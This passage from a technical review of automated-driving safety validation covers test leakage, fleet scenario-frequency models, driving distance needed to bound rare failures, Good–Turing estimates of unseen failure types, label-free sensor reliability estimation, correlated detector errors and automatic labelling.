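Suppose engineers train the network on the nine misses from the random sample, and the next version detects all nine pedestrians. The estimate of untriggered misses falls from 900 to zero, but the network may have learned only those nine scenes and still miss most of the other 891 pedestrians. Once engineers have used the clips for training, they need a new random sample for testing.

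Leakage can occur even when no clip appears in both the training and test sets. For example, a lorry may stand outside a building site for a month, with Monday's recording of it in the training set and Tuesday's in the test set. Abrecht and colleagues note that the Cityscapes dataset reduces this risk by assigning each city to only one of its sets.

Testing in cities left out of the training set gives a good estimate of how the software will do in a new city, but it may be too pessimistic for a fleet that will keep driving on roads from its training set. For that fleet, engineers can train on recordings up to June and test on a random sample from July, which will contain familiar roads in roughly the proportion the fleet will encounter. The stationary lorry may still be there in July, but the released software would encounter it too.

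Repeated testing can also leak information, even if developers never see the test clips. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and each averages nine misses in a random sample. If their results varied independently, there would be a 68% chance that the best-looking version had four misses or fewer. The company would then choose that version and report less than half its true miss rate. Real versions resemble one another, which makes the effect smaller. Abrecht and colleagues recommend a hold-out set that developers cannot access, but warn that its scores still leak information if developers test against it repeatedly. A fleet helps here because it can collect a new sample for the final test of each release.

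### The Mercedes-Benz and Tübingen scenario model

To turn a miss rate into a risk, engineers also need to know how often each kind of encounter happens. Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen are working together to estimate these frequencies using data from customers' cars. In 2024, Reichenbächer and colleagues described the project's aim as representing the probabilities of driving scenarios across the whole population of road traffic.

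The project starts with the summaries described earlier, in which six coefficients replace a series of positions. Software combines signals from the car's internal network with a detailed map to measure where each vehicle is along and across its lane. At every moment, it assigns each vehicle one lengthwise action, such as braking, and one sideways action, such as changing lanes. It can then search for sequences, such as a car cutting in and immediately slowing down. The fitted speed curve must give the same distance that the car measured, or small errors would add up over a long drive.

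The 2024 paper left open which type of curve suited which action and how to represent the joint distribution of all the parameters. The researchers planned to examine Bayesian networks, which describe how variables depend on one another. The project did not cover collecting the data on the car or transmitting it.

A later paper, *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues, 2025), estimates the joint distribution for two scenarios in which the vehicle ahead brakes. Both are related to the United Nations regulation for Level 3 lane-keeping systems. In the emergency-braking scenario, four numbers describe each case: the car's speed, the time gap to the vehicle ahead, that vehicle's sideways offset and its deceleration. The other scenario has five. Mercedes-Benz customers' cars supplied 13.6 million cases of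 the emergency-braking scenario and 4.1 million of the other.

Separate distributions for speed and gap would not be enough. In one dense part of the data, time gaps shrank as speed rose, so treating the two as independent would give the wrong number of fast, close approaches. A copula describes this dependence separately from the individual distributions:

f(x₁, …, x_d) = f₁(x₁) × … × f_d(x_d) × c(u₁, …, u_d).

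Each fⱼ is the distribution of one parameter, and uⱼ is the share of cases in which that parameter is no larger than xⱼ. The function c is the copula. If it equals 1 everywhere, the parameters are independent.

The researchers compared a Gaussian mixture with a simple Gaussian copula and a mixture copula that combines the two. For each model, they measured the Sinkhorn distance, which is roughly the effort needed to move the generated points until they match the real ones, so a lower distance is better.

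| Model | Emergency braking | Second braking scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 0.542 | 1.65 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.511 | 11.8 |
| Mixture copula | 0.436 | 1.69 |

The simple copula took less than a minute to fit but did badly on the second scenario. The mixture copula and the Gaussian mixture took between about five minutes and half an hour on an ordinary computer. The mixture copula was best on emergency braking and about level with the Gaussian mixture on the second scenario, so neither is clearly the better choice. The scores measure fit across all cases, so they don't show whether a model is accurate in the rare extremes where collisions are most likely.

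*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) also fits copulas to fleet data. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (2025) estimates such distributions from only 2,916 cases of vehicles cutting in, taken from the highD drone recordings that Hosten and colleagues used. The Mercedes-Benz dataset is about 6,000 times as large.

But the Mercedes-Benz cars sent a report only if their assistance systems detected a critical situation and the customer had agreed to share data. Reichenbächer and colleagues acknowledge that their distribution describes critical situations rather than all traffic. They argue that only critical scenarios matter for validation, and that one could calculate the probabilities of these scenarios by factoring in how often critical situations arise. This is reasonable for testing a planner, if someone supplies that missing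 frequency.

It doesn't work for perception failures, because a car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead may send no report. The drone recordings are far fewer, but they don't depend on what a car detected.

The 2025 paper also leaves out road and weather conditions, so its model can't give the probability of hard braking in fog, for example. The method doesn't yet include categorical parameters and hasn't been applied to vehicles cutting in.

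### From a detector's miss rate to collisions

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, a paper from the Lithuanian company Sensmetry, combine exposure and perception performance in a deliberately simple example. A car drives at constant speed along a straight road where stationary obstacles sometimes appear. The expected number of collisions per kilometre is

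(obstacles per km) × P(the car fails to brake in time for an obstacle).

The car brakes when its estimated distance to an obstacle falls below a threshold c. It needs a shorter distance b to stop. While it travels from c to b, the perception system produces k distance estimates, and the car can hit the obstacle only if every one of them is above c. All k estimates can't fail more often than the most reliable one does, so

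P(the car fails to brake in time) ≤ the smallest failure probability among the k estimates.

Failure probabilities can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. If three estimates each fail 10% of the time, multiplying gives a 0.1% chance that all three fail at once. But if dark objects cause all the failures, the three estimates fail together and the true figure is 10%. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore assume complete dependence when they argue that a system is safe. When they argue that a system is unsafe, they make the opposite assumption, which gives the system the benefit of the doubt. Between the two results, the evidence is inconclusive.

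Suppose engineers show with 95% confidence that there is less than one obstacle per 100 km, and with 95% confidence that the detector fails for fewer than one obstacle in 1,000. They can then claim with at least 90% confidence that there is less than one collision per 100,000 km, because the chance that at least one of the two bounds is wrong is at most 5% + 5% = 10%.

The paper also gives the amount of data needed to support a stricter claim of less than one collision per million kilometres, with 90% confidence. Engineers have to show that there is less than one obstacle per 1,000 km and less than one failure per 1,000 obstacles. If both true rates are half those limits, 15,922 perception samples and about 26,500 km of road observations give engineers at least an 80% chance of showing each one. The company can also reuse the obstacle count when it changes the detector, whereas it would have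 to repeat a test of the whole car from the start.

Among other simplifications, the example treats unnecessary braking as harmless, although on a real road it could cause a rear-end collision. The 15,922 samples should also come from separate approaches to obstacles, because many frames from the same approach would have a much smaller effective sample size.

At one obstacle per 2,000 km, collecting that many approaches in ordinary driving would take about 32 million km. Staged tests need far less driving, but the obstacles on the test track have to resemble those on real roads. A million cars that each drive 50 km a day would cover the 32 million km in less than a day, but finding the obstacles in their recordings is difficult. Vaicenavicius and colleagues require engineers to choose frames independently of the sensors' output, which rules out saving a clip whenever the detector reports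 an obstacle nearby. Such a trigger would collect plenty of obstacles, but it would leave out those the detector missed, such as an overturned lorry.

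## How much driving it takes to bound a rare failure

In the pedestrian example, a random sample of 99,000 encounters contained nine misses. If it had contained none, engineers could only have set an upper limit on the miss rate. The same reasoning applies to crashes and deaths, where engineers hope to see none.

### No failures in N miles

Suppose a system fails λ times per mile on average, and its failures are independent. The probability that it drives N miles without failing is e^(−λN). The 95% upper limit on λ is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

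e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3/N.

If the true failure rate were above 3/N per mile, the chance of driving N miles without a failure would be less than 1 in 20. Statisticians use 3/N as an upper limit on the rate and call this the rule of three. One failure in N miles raises the limit to 4.7/N, and two raise it to 6.3/N. The same rule applies to encounters, so with no misses in 99,000 encounters, the limit on the miss rate is 0.003%. That would allow up to 300 misses among the 9.9 million encounters that fired no trigger.

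Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applies this reasoning to US roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous vehicle is at least that safe, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are more common than deaths, so the same test for them needs only 3.9 million miles.

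These are minimum distances, because they assume no failures. A system exactly as safe as US drivers has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one with half their death rate has a 22% chance. A company whose system really has a 20% lower death rate than US drivers needs 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. If the rate is 5% lower, the company needs 215 billion miles.

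Fleets have grown since then. Waymo's 4,000 or so robotaxis, driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour, would cover 275 million miles in under four months. Covering 11 billion would take them about 13 years, and the company would release many new versions of its software in that time. Customer cars could cover the shorter distance in days, but their drivers prevent many crashes, so the death count would measure the driver and the software together.

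*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list by a researcher who has revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem, argues that assuming nothing changes is still useful. If a company's evidence falls short even under that generous assumption, its claim is too optimistic.

### Why two billion hours rather than three

A system that passes a test based on a 95% confidence limit can have less than a 95% chance of being safe enough, as Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) show in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 candidate systems meet a safety target, and that the test passes half of those 200 and 5% of the other 800. Then 40 of the 140 systems that pass, or 29%, do not meet the target.

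A Bayesian calculation gives the probability directly, but it needs a prior, which is a starting belief about the failure rate. Berk and colleagues use a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ).

After x failures in t hours, a becomes a + x and b becomes b + t, so a and b act roughly like failures and hours already recorded. An engineer with no earlier evidence sets b close to zero but still has to choose a.

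With a = 1, the prior gives all failure rates equal weight, and the 95% limit after t hours without a failure is 3/t, which matches the rule of three. With a = 0.5, a common choice known as Jeffreys' prior, the density is proportional to 1/√λ, so lower rates get more weight and the limit falls to 1.92/t. The table gives the driving needed to show fewer than one failure per billion hours.

| Prior | Hours needed with no failures | Hours needed with one failure |
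|---|---|---|
| Flat (a = 1) | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Jeffreys (a = 0.5) | 1.9 billion | 3.9 billion |

In *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) estimate that it would take about 2 billion hours of driving to show that a car meets a failure-rate target borrowed from civil aviation. If cars average 30 miles an hour, that target is about 1/300 of the US road death rate. A million cars that each drive an hour a day would need five and a half years to log those hours. Berk and colleagues use Jeffreys' prior and call it conservative, but a flat prior is stricter. It would require about 3 billion hours, and the extra billion comes entirely from the choice of prior.

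The test hours also have to match the weather the system will meet. In Berk and colleagues' example with a looser target, the test takes 19.2 million hours, and 960,000 of them must be in snow.

Real evidence from earlier testing can shorten the drive. If simulation and track tests were worth a billion failure-free hours, b would start at one billion and about 0.9 billion hours would remain. But that billion would need justifying, and it seems hard to justify precisely. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only the parts of their prior that they can defend, and the method uses the worst-case prior consistent with those parts.

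### Trillions of labelled frames

Perception tests need labelled images as well as driving distance. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates that a company would have to label between 1.5 trillion and 23,000 trillion frames, depending on five assumptions, to show directly that its perception software is safer than a human driver.

| Assumption | Best case | Worst case |
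|---|---|---|
| Distance a human drives per death | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m |
| Factor for statistical confidence | 3 (95%) | 9.2 (99.99%) |
| How much safer than a human | 10 times | 100 times |
| Perception's share of the permitted risk | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| **Labelled frames needed** | **1.5 trillion** | **23,000 trillion** |

The 250 million km figure comes from Germany's recorded 2019 rate of 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres. On motorways the rate was 1.1, so testing a motorway feature would take 3.6 times as many frames. The worst case adds a rough tenfold margin, partly because many of the people killed did not cause the crash.

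The ten-metre spacing between frames is a guess. At 120 km/h a car covers ten metres in 0.3 seconds, and a lorry looks much the same from 150 metres as from 140, so engineers could probably label fewer frames on an empty motorway. In a city, a child might be visible between parked cars while the vehicle travels only a few metres, and ten-metre spacing could miss the child. Gottschalk and colleagues refuse to discard frames merely because they look harmless, since fatal crashes involving autopilots have begun in scenes a person would have considered safe.

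The confidence factor again comes from the rule of three, with a stricter version for the worst case. Both versions apply only if the test finds no fatal failure.

The last two assumptions are judgements about acceptable risk. Gottschalk and colleagues suppose that people will expect machines to be at least ten times as safe as themselves, and they reserve part of the permitted risk for failures outside perception. Without the tenfold safety requirement, the best case falls to 150 billion frames. Allocating all of the permitted risk to perception as well would reduce it to 75 billion, which would still take more than 6 billion hours to label at five minutes a frame. Counting injuries instead of deaths lowers the number further, because injuries are about 127 times as common. That change alone would cut the original best case to about 12 billion frames.

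Gottschalk and colleagues put the price of a label between €0.78 and €22.50. At the lower price, labelling would cost about €1.2 trillion in the best case, a third of Germany's GDP in 2019. This is the part of the argument that automatic labelling weakens most. If a server could label a frame for a hundredth of a cent, the best case would cost €150 million. But the labels would have to be more reliable than the detector under test, because if the labelling network misses the same pedestrian as the detector, the test counts the miss as a correct result.

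A larger fleet mainly shortens the time needed to cover the distance. The best case requires 15 billion km, which a million cars driving 50 km a day would cover in 300 days. The worst case would still take them more than 1,200 years. Supervised driving counts toward the distance, because if the system misses a pedestrian in a recording, that is a failure even if the driver braked.

Uploading the frames is harder. At one megabyte per frame, as the paper assumes, each car would have to send 1.5 terabytes, which would take 125 years at the one gigabyte a month allowed earlier. Compressing the frames to a twentieth of their size would cut this to about six years. Automatic labelling and a larger fleet do not change the confidence factor or the two judgements about risk. Redundant sensors could reduce the volume of data if their errors were independent.

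### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

An upper limit on the total failure rate gives no information about what the failures will look like. Suppose engineers collect 1,000 perception failures from a random sample of driving and sort them into types. Forty of the types contain only one failure. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next failure will be of a new type is

f₁/n = 40/1,000 = 4%,

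where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of failures.

This works because a failure picked at random from the 1,000 has a 4% chance of being the only one of its type, which means that none of the other 999 match it. The next failure on the road is compared with 1,000 earlier failures instead of 999, so its chance of being a new type is also about 4%.

Good and Turing worked on the idea while trying to break the Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the Good-Turing estimator's worst-case mean squared error is about 0.6/n for n failures. With 1,000 failures, the typical error is at most 2.5 percentage points, whatever the true mix of types.

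The estimate gives the total probability of the unseen types, not the probability of each one. The 4% could be 40 types that each account for 0.1% of failures, or 4,000 that each account for 0.001%. Engineers could find most of the first group by collecting a few thousand more failures, but they would need hundreds of thousands to find most of the second. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the 4% might include most of the deadly failures or none of them.

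The estimate depends heavily on how engineers define a type of failure. If they put every miss into one category called "missed object", no type occurs only once and the estimate is zero. If they divide each type by weather, light and distance, many more failures become the only example of their type. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found a similar effect with movement sensors worn by people. They sorted recordings into 14 activities, then divided these by sensor tilt to get 44 types, and by intensity of movement to get 78. Each time, a larger share of the data fell into types with few examples. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data lay in types with fewer than five examples.

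It makes sense to group a fleet's failures by the fix that would remove them. If the same merging rule caused the system to lose one pedestrian beside a van and another beside a bus, the two failures belong to one type. But engineers often learn the cause only after investigating the failure, and with a neural network they may never be sure of it.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent draws from a world that stays the same. A software update or the arrival of electric scooters changes that world. Repeated recordings aren't independent, and they can make the estimate too low. If 30 commuters record the same odd failure at one crossing, it no longer counts as a type seen once, though it may be just as local and unusual. A more basic problem is that a type of failure that never fires a trigger can't appear in the collection.

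Rare cases can also occur within familiar scenario categories. *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) compares the search for missing categories to ecologists' problem of estimating how many species they haven't seen, but its experiment concerns variation within categories. The experiment used 63 hours of recorded driving to build simulated tests for a simple adaptive cruise control. Just before the 37th hour, a car travelling at 27.9 m/s approached a vehicle travelling at 11.5 m/s. That one case visibly raised the estimated crash risk for approaching slower vehicles, because most of the crashes happened at such extremes. Even with all 63 hours, the uncertainty was 56% of the estimated risk.

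### When rare types make up most of the failures

Consider two hypothetical systems that each fail once per 10,000 km. The first has 100 types of failure, and each type occurs once per million km. The second has 100,000 types, and each occurs once per billion km. Each system's fleet drives 10 million km and records about 1,000 failures, and engineers fix every type they see.

The first fleet encounters each failure type about ten times, so the fixes remove nearly all of its failures. The second fleet encounters almost 1,000 different types, and fixing them lowers its failure rate by only 1%. Before anyone starts on the fixes, the Good–Turing estimate can predict the share of failures that would remain afterward. It is close to zero for the first fleet and about 99% for the second.

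A real system probably has some common types of failure and a long tail of rare ones. The first rounds of fixes then bring large improvements, and progress slows as the remaining failures become more varied. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), the safety engineer Philip Koopman warned that with a heavy tail of surprises, repeatedly driving, failing and fixing could never reach acceptable safety. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies the argument to the search for unknown hazardous scenarios under ISO 21448. If the tail is heavy, a company that has fixed every known hazard might still be unable to afford to find enough of the unknown ones.

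In a mailing-list post, *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, Squair (2018) summarises Koopman's point that very rare events start to appear once a company puts many more vehicles on the road. A million cars each driving 50 km a day would encounter each of the second system's failure types about every 20 days, and would have 5,000 failures a day in total. Engineers would learn about failure types that a small test fleet would never find, but only after customers had encountered them.

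It is still unclear how heavy the tail of failures is. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) finds that a power law fits the rare extremes of driving behaviour much better than a bell curve does, for both people and automated vehicles. But this finding is about how vehicles move, and the types of perception failure could follow a different pattern. The two-fleet example is also too pessimistic in assuming that each fix removes only one type of failure. Retraining a network on overturned lorries may also help it detect overturned buses and caravans. Koopman expects some benefit from this kind of generalisation but doubts that it will be enough.

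His answer is that vehicles must detect unexpected situations and stay safe in them. More recently, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman called remote assistance the "unlikely hero" and asked for a more serious look at how well it works. Remote assistance helps when a car detects that it is stuck, but if the car classifies a lane blocked by an overturned lorry as empty, nothing triggers a request for help.

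### Random miles or chosen scenarios

Rare situations may cause many of the failures, so companies build difficult scenarios in simulation or on a test track rather than wait for them to occur. Zhao and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary driving in a simple mathematical model and found that neither is always better.

The model has one bug, which causes a failure in a random scenario with probability q. Engineers fix the bug completely as soon as a test reveals it. After t random scenarios from ordinary driving, the expected failure probability is

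q(1 − q)^t.

For scenario-based testing, engineers divide driving into n types of scenario and run tᵢ tests of type i. If a test of that type reveals the bug with probability dᵢ, the expected failure probability is

q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ.

Suppose there are 100 types and a budget of 10,000 tests, so each type gets 100 tests. A bug affects only one type and causes a failure in 1% of its cases. The better method depends on how common that type is on the road.

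| Share of ordinary driving | Chance that random driving finds the bug | Chance that scenario tests find it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 99% | 63% |

Scenario tests work better than ordinary driving when the scenario type with the bug makes up less than 1/n of driving, here 1%, because they test that type more often. When the type is more common, too many of the scenario tests go to other types. If the bug can appear in every type, scenario tests are better only if they reveal it more often than ordinary driving does.

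Finding more bugs doesn't necessarily make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing one of these hardly changes the risk to a single user. But a fleet of a million cars that each drive an hour a day would hit such a bug about eight times a year, and if each failure kills someone, the bug is well worth finding. The model leaves out severity, so we can't use it to decide how much effort to spend on rare but deadly failures.

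Engineers still need data from ordinary driving to turn scenario results into a failure rate, because they have to know how common each type of scenario is, and those frequencies change with new roads and road works. Simulation adds further error. In an illustration by Zhao and colleagues, 50,000 simulated scenarios give a near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. Allowing for a simulator that may be wrong by two percentage points widens the range to between 0.7% and 5.0%. Running more simulations would narrow this range only slightly, because the allowance for the simulator alone spans four percentage points. Engineers can reduce the allowance only by improving the simulator or comparing it with more real driving.

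## Estimating perception errors without labelled truth

Counting the objects a perception system misses requires ground truth, but people can label only a tiny share of what a fleet records, and customers' cars carry no reference sensors. *Label-Free Model Failure Detection* (2024) points out that developers evaluate models on small labelled datasets while vehicles drive millions of miles, so the datasets leave out many kinds of failure. Engineers can estimate errors from the unlabelled recordings, mainly by inferring each sensor's error rates from how often the sensors agree or by having a slow, powerful model label the recordings afterwards.

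### Inferring errors from agreement

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Audi developed the first approach. As Berk and colleagues explain in their 2018 overview, it reduces the surroundings to the yes-or-no question of whether a chosen area, such as a stretch of lane ahead, contains at least one object. At each moment, every sensor either reports an object there or doesn't. The true answer is a hidden variable, which the model includes although nobody observes it.

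Let q be the share of moments when an object is present. Sensor i reports an object with probability dᵢ if one is there (its detection probability) and with probability fᵢ if the area is empty (its false-alarm probability). If the sensors make their errors independently, the probability that all three report an object is

q d₁d₂d₃ + (1 − q) f₁f₂f₃.

The first term covers correct detections, and the second covers three simultaneous false alarms. For a sensor that reports nothing, 1 − d replaces d and 1 − f replaces f. The n sensors can produce 2ⁿ patterns of reports, and software searches for the values of q, d and f that best fit how often each pattern occurs. Berk and colleagues use Bayesian estimation, which gives a range of plausible values for each probability.

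Suppose a car checks the same area with a camera, a radar and a lidar at a million separate moments. The last column of this invented example contains information the engineers don't have.

| Sensors reporting an object | Moments | Moments with a real object (hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, radar and lidar | 68,409 | 68,400 |
| Camera and radar | 4,041 | 3,600 |
| Camera and lidar | 17,271 | 17,100 |
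| Radar and lidar | 8,491 | 7,600 |
| Camera only | 9,279 | 900 |
| Radar only | 44,059 | 400 |
| Lidar only | 18,829 | 1,900 |
| None | 829,621 | 100 |

When two sensors agree, they are usually right, so engineers can use them to check the third. The camera and lidar both report an object at 85,680 moments, and the radar also reports one at 68,409 of these, so a good first estimate of the radar's detection probability is 79.8%. The camera and lidar both report nothing at 873,680 moments, and the radar reports an object at 44,059 of these, so its false-alarm probability is about 5.0%. The same calculation works for the other two sensors.

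| Sensor | Detection, first estimate | Detection, true value | False alarm, first estimate | False alarm, true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 89.0% | 90% | 1.1% | 1% |
| Radar | 79.8% | 80% | 5.0% | 5% |
| Lidar | 94.4% | 95% | 2.2% | 2% |

The first estimates are slightly off because two sensors sometimes agree and are both wrong. The full model allows for this and recovers the true values exactly, though only because the example has no random variation.

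### What the method has to assume

The method needs at least three sensors. With three, the shares of the eight patterns must add up to one, so seven of them are independent, which matches the seven unknowns (three detection probabilities, three false-alarm probabilities and q). Two sensors give only three independent shares for five unknowns, so many different answers would fit equally well.

Even with three sensors, a second solution fits the counts perfectly. In that solution, objects are present 90% of the time, and the camera detects 1% of them and raises a false alarm in 90% of empty moments. Engineers rule it out by assuming that each sensor is more likely to report an object when there is one than when there isn't.

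The sensors must also observe the same thing. If the radar mistakenly places a car in the next lane, the method counts a miss in the car's actual lane and a false alarm in the other, even though the radar detected the car. The error probabilities must also stay roughly constant within the data. If heavy rain makes every sensor worse, pooling wet and dry hours makes the sensors' errors look related, so the two are better analysed separately.

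The most doubtful assumption is that the sensors' errors are independent, given whether an object is present. Suppose that another 500 moments contain an overturned lorry that all three sensors miss. They increase the count of moments with no report, 829,621, by only 0.06%. The model treats them as empty road and still estimates that all three sensors missed about 100 objects, when the true number is about 600.

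More sensors help to some extent because they give engineers extra numbers for estimating how errors depend on one another. Five sensors, for example, give 31 independent numbers for 11 unknowns. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, showed with synthetic data that the method finds the correct reliabilities if its model of this dependence is adequate. They say the main challenge is checking that model without the truth. Adding sensors does not reveal an object that all of them miss, because it leaves the same pattern as an empty road.

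### Two tests on real data

*Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) tested the method on real recordings from an area covered by five sensors. The method's estimates didn't exactly match the ground truth, which came from a high-resolution lidar and human labels, but they were of the same order of magnitude.

That is accurate enough to show that one sensor is far worse than another, but not for a safety argument. If two sensors each miss 3% of objects and the estimate for each is 1%, the product of their estimated miss rates will be too low by a factor of nine.

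Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, used object data derived from Waymo's open dataset. Their software first converted lists of objects into the yes-or-no form that the method needs. Some of the estimates were close, but the results were not robust to changes in the parameters. This is a serious problem for a fleet, because engineers without labels can't tell which settings gave the close estimates.

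The method therefore seems more useful for monitoring than for proof. If the estimated miss rate of one camera model doubles after a software update while the settings stay the same, engineers have a good reason to pull and label some clips.

### Voting among sensors

Comparing sensor reports could also make the whole system safer. In k-out-of-n voting, the car passes an object to the planner only if at least k of its n sensors report it. A false alarm reaches the planner if at least k sensors raise it at the same time, and a real object fails to reach it if at least n − k + 1 sensors miss the object. The table shows the results for three sensors with independent errors, each of which misses 10% of objects and raises a false alarm in 2% of moments when no object is present.

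| Sensors that must agree | Objects missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

Two-out-of-three voting reduces both kinds of error and could also greatly reduce the test driving needed. In their 2018 overview, Berk and colleagues calculate that, with independent errors, the system could meet their target of one error per billion hours even if each sensor made an error about once every 670 hours. Demonstrating that sensor error rate could take roughly 1,000 hours of driving instead of 2 billion. If the errors were completely dependent, testing would again require 2 billion hours.

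The trouble is that even a small dependence matters. For two detectors that each fail with probability p, and whose failures have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two detectors each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million cases. If their failures have a correlation of 0.6, they fail together about 6 times in 100,000 cases, which is 6,000 times as often. Adding the second detector then prevents only 40% of the first one's failures.

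When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the probability that one sensor fails given that another has just failed. Berk and colleagues (2017) calculated its effect on a voting system of three sensors that each make one error per 10 million hours. A correlation of just 0.00001 made the system's error rate about 7 million times higher than it would be if the errors were independent. The system would still make about 30,000 times fewer errors than a single sensor.

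Majority voting is a simplification, and Berk and colleagues expect real sensor fusion to do better. They also expect only weak dependence between cameras, radar and lidar because these work on different physical principles. That is plausible for glare, which affects cameras but not radar, but a van may hide a pedestrian from all three.

### How often neural networks fail together

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on two academic datasets and measured the correlation between each pair's errors. EMNIST contains handwritten letters, and CIFAR10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks were trained on the same images. Training them on separate images reduced it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Changing the networks' architecture or starting weights made almost no difference.

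The networks' errors were more strongly correlated on images where they were confident. The correlation was close to 1 for the letters with the most confident predictions, compared with 0.25 to 0.45 for those with the least confident. This may be because some test labels are wrong, in which case any good network would be marked wrong on the same images. Whatever the cause, comparing two such networks in a fleet would reveal few of their confident errors.

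The researchers then tried training the networks to make different mistakes. Strong pressure to disagree brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. With weaker pressure, the correlation was about 0.5 and the pair's combined accuracy rose by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%.

Giving the networks different inputs reduced the correlation much further. In another experiment, five networks each viewed three-dimensional digits from a different angle, and their errors had an average correlation of about 0.25. All five were wrong on about 3% of the digits, compared with about 0.09% if their errors had been independent and their individual accuracies the same.

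The experiments used small images and simple classification tasks, and the "different sensors" were only different views of the same shape. So we can't use the results to estimate the correlation between a car's camera and its radar, but they show that engineers have to measure independence rather than assume it.

Measuring the correlation between two detectors' failures takes a lot of data, because the evidence consists of cases in which both fail. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a low enough correlation takes about as much labelled data as testing the whole system directly. Their best-case test of 1.5 trillion frames would shrink to 52 million with two independent detectors, but a correlation of 0.01 would raise that to 37 billion.

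### Labels from slow offline models

The other approach is to create labels automatically, using slow models that run on a server and draw on later frames, as Tesla did in 2021. *A Differentiable Optimization Framework for Registering Sequential Bounding Boxes* (2026) describes the usual process as "detect-track-refine". A detector finds objects at each moment, a tracker links them over time, and a third program corrects each object's position and size using the whole track. If a van appears as a few laser points at 100 metres and a clear shape at 15 metres, the software can use the close view to correct the box it estimated for the van at 100 metres.

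Using an object's whole track also helps to remove false alarms. *MotionSync* (2026) checks how well a tracked object agrees with the labels of the laser points inside it, and averages that agreement over the object's time in view. A program running in real time can't calculate this average because it doesn't have the later frames.

*Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021) compared automatic vehicle labels with human ones on five Waymo sequences, using average precision, a score out of 100 that falls with both misses and false alarms. The average human labeller scored 86.45, and the automatic labels scored about one point lower. *DetZero* (2023) beat the average human score on the same five sequences.

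*UniLiPs* (2026) covered harder conditions than earlier work, producing automatic labels for motorway driving at distances of up to 250 metres. A detector trained on 20% ground truth and 80% automatic labels performed almost as well as one trained entirely on ground truth.

Software that beat human labellers had more information than they did, which makes the result less impressive. According to *DetZero*, the human score measures how closely people who labelled single frames agreed with the official labels, which were based on several frames. The software had the whole sequence. The score also depends heavily on how precisely the boxes fit. In the 2021 comparison, the human score was 86.45 when a box had to overlap the official one by 70%, but only 60.49 at 80%. A high score therefore doesn't show how many objects the labels miss entirely.

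### Misses that the labels share

Objects missing from the labels are the main danger when engineers use automatic labels to test a detector. Suppose a car passes a million pedestrians and its detector misses 1,000 of them. The offline model that produces the labels misses 2,000, including 600 of the same people. Scored against these labels, the detector appears to miss only 400 pedestrians, so its miss rate looks like 0.04% instead of 0.1%. The test also counts the 1,400 pedestrians whom the detector found and the offline model missed as false alarms, and changing the detector to ignore them would make it worse.

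The published systems have blind spots of this kind. The *DetZero* labels contained fewer pedestrians than the human labels, and the missing ones included distant, difficult cases. A detector trained on the *DetZero* labels produced fewer false alarms, but a test that used those labels as truth would not count it as an error when a detector missed the same distant pedestrians. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) reports that MS3D++, a common labelling framework, discards cyclists during refinement. The researchers had to modify the process to keep them.

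Offline models can also face unfamiliar data. In *Do Spinning Radar Doppler Velocity Measurements Improve Vehicle Detection and Tracking?* (2026), the new recordings were out of distribution for the lidar detectors meant to label them. The researchers used MS3D++ because it combines several detectors from other datasets and refines the result over time. The labels therefore depend less on any one detector's weaknesses, but all the detectors may still miss the same kind of object.

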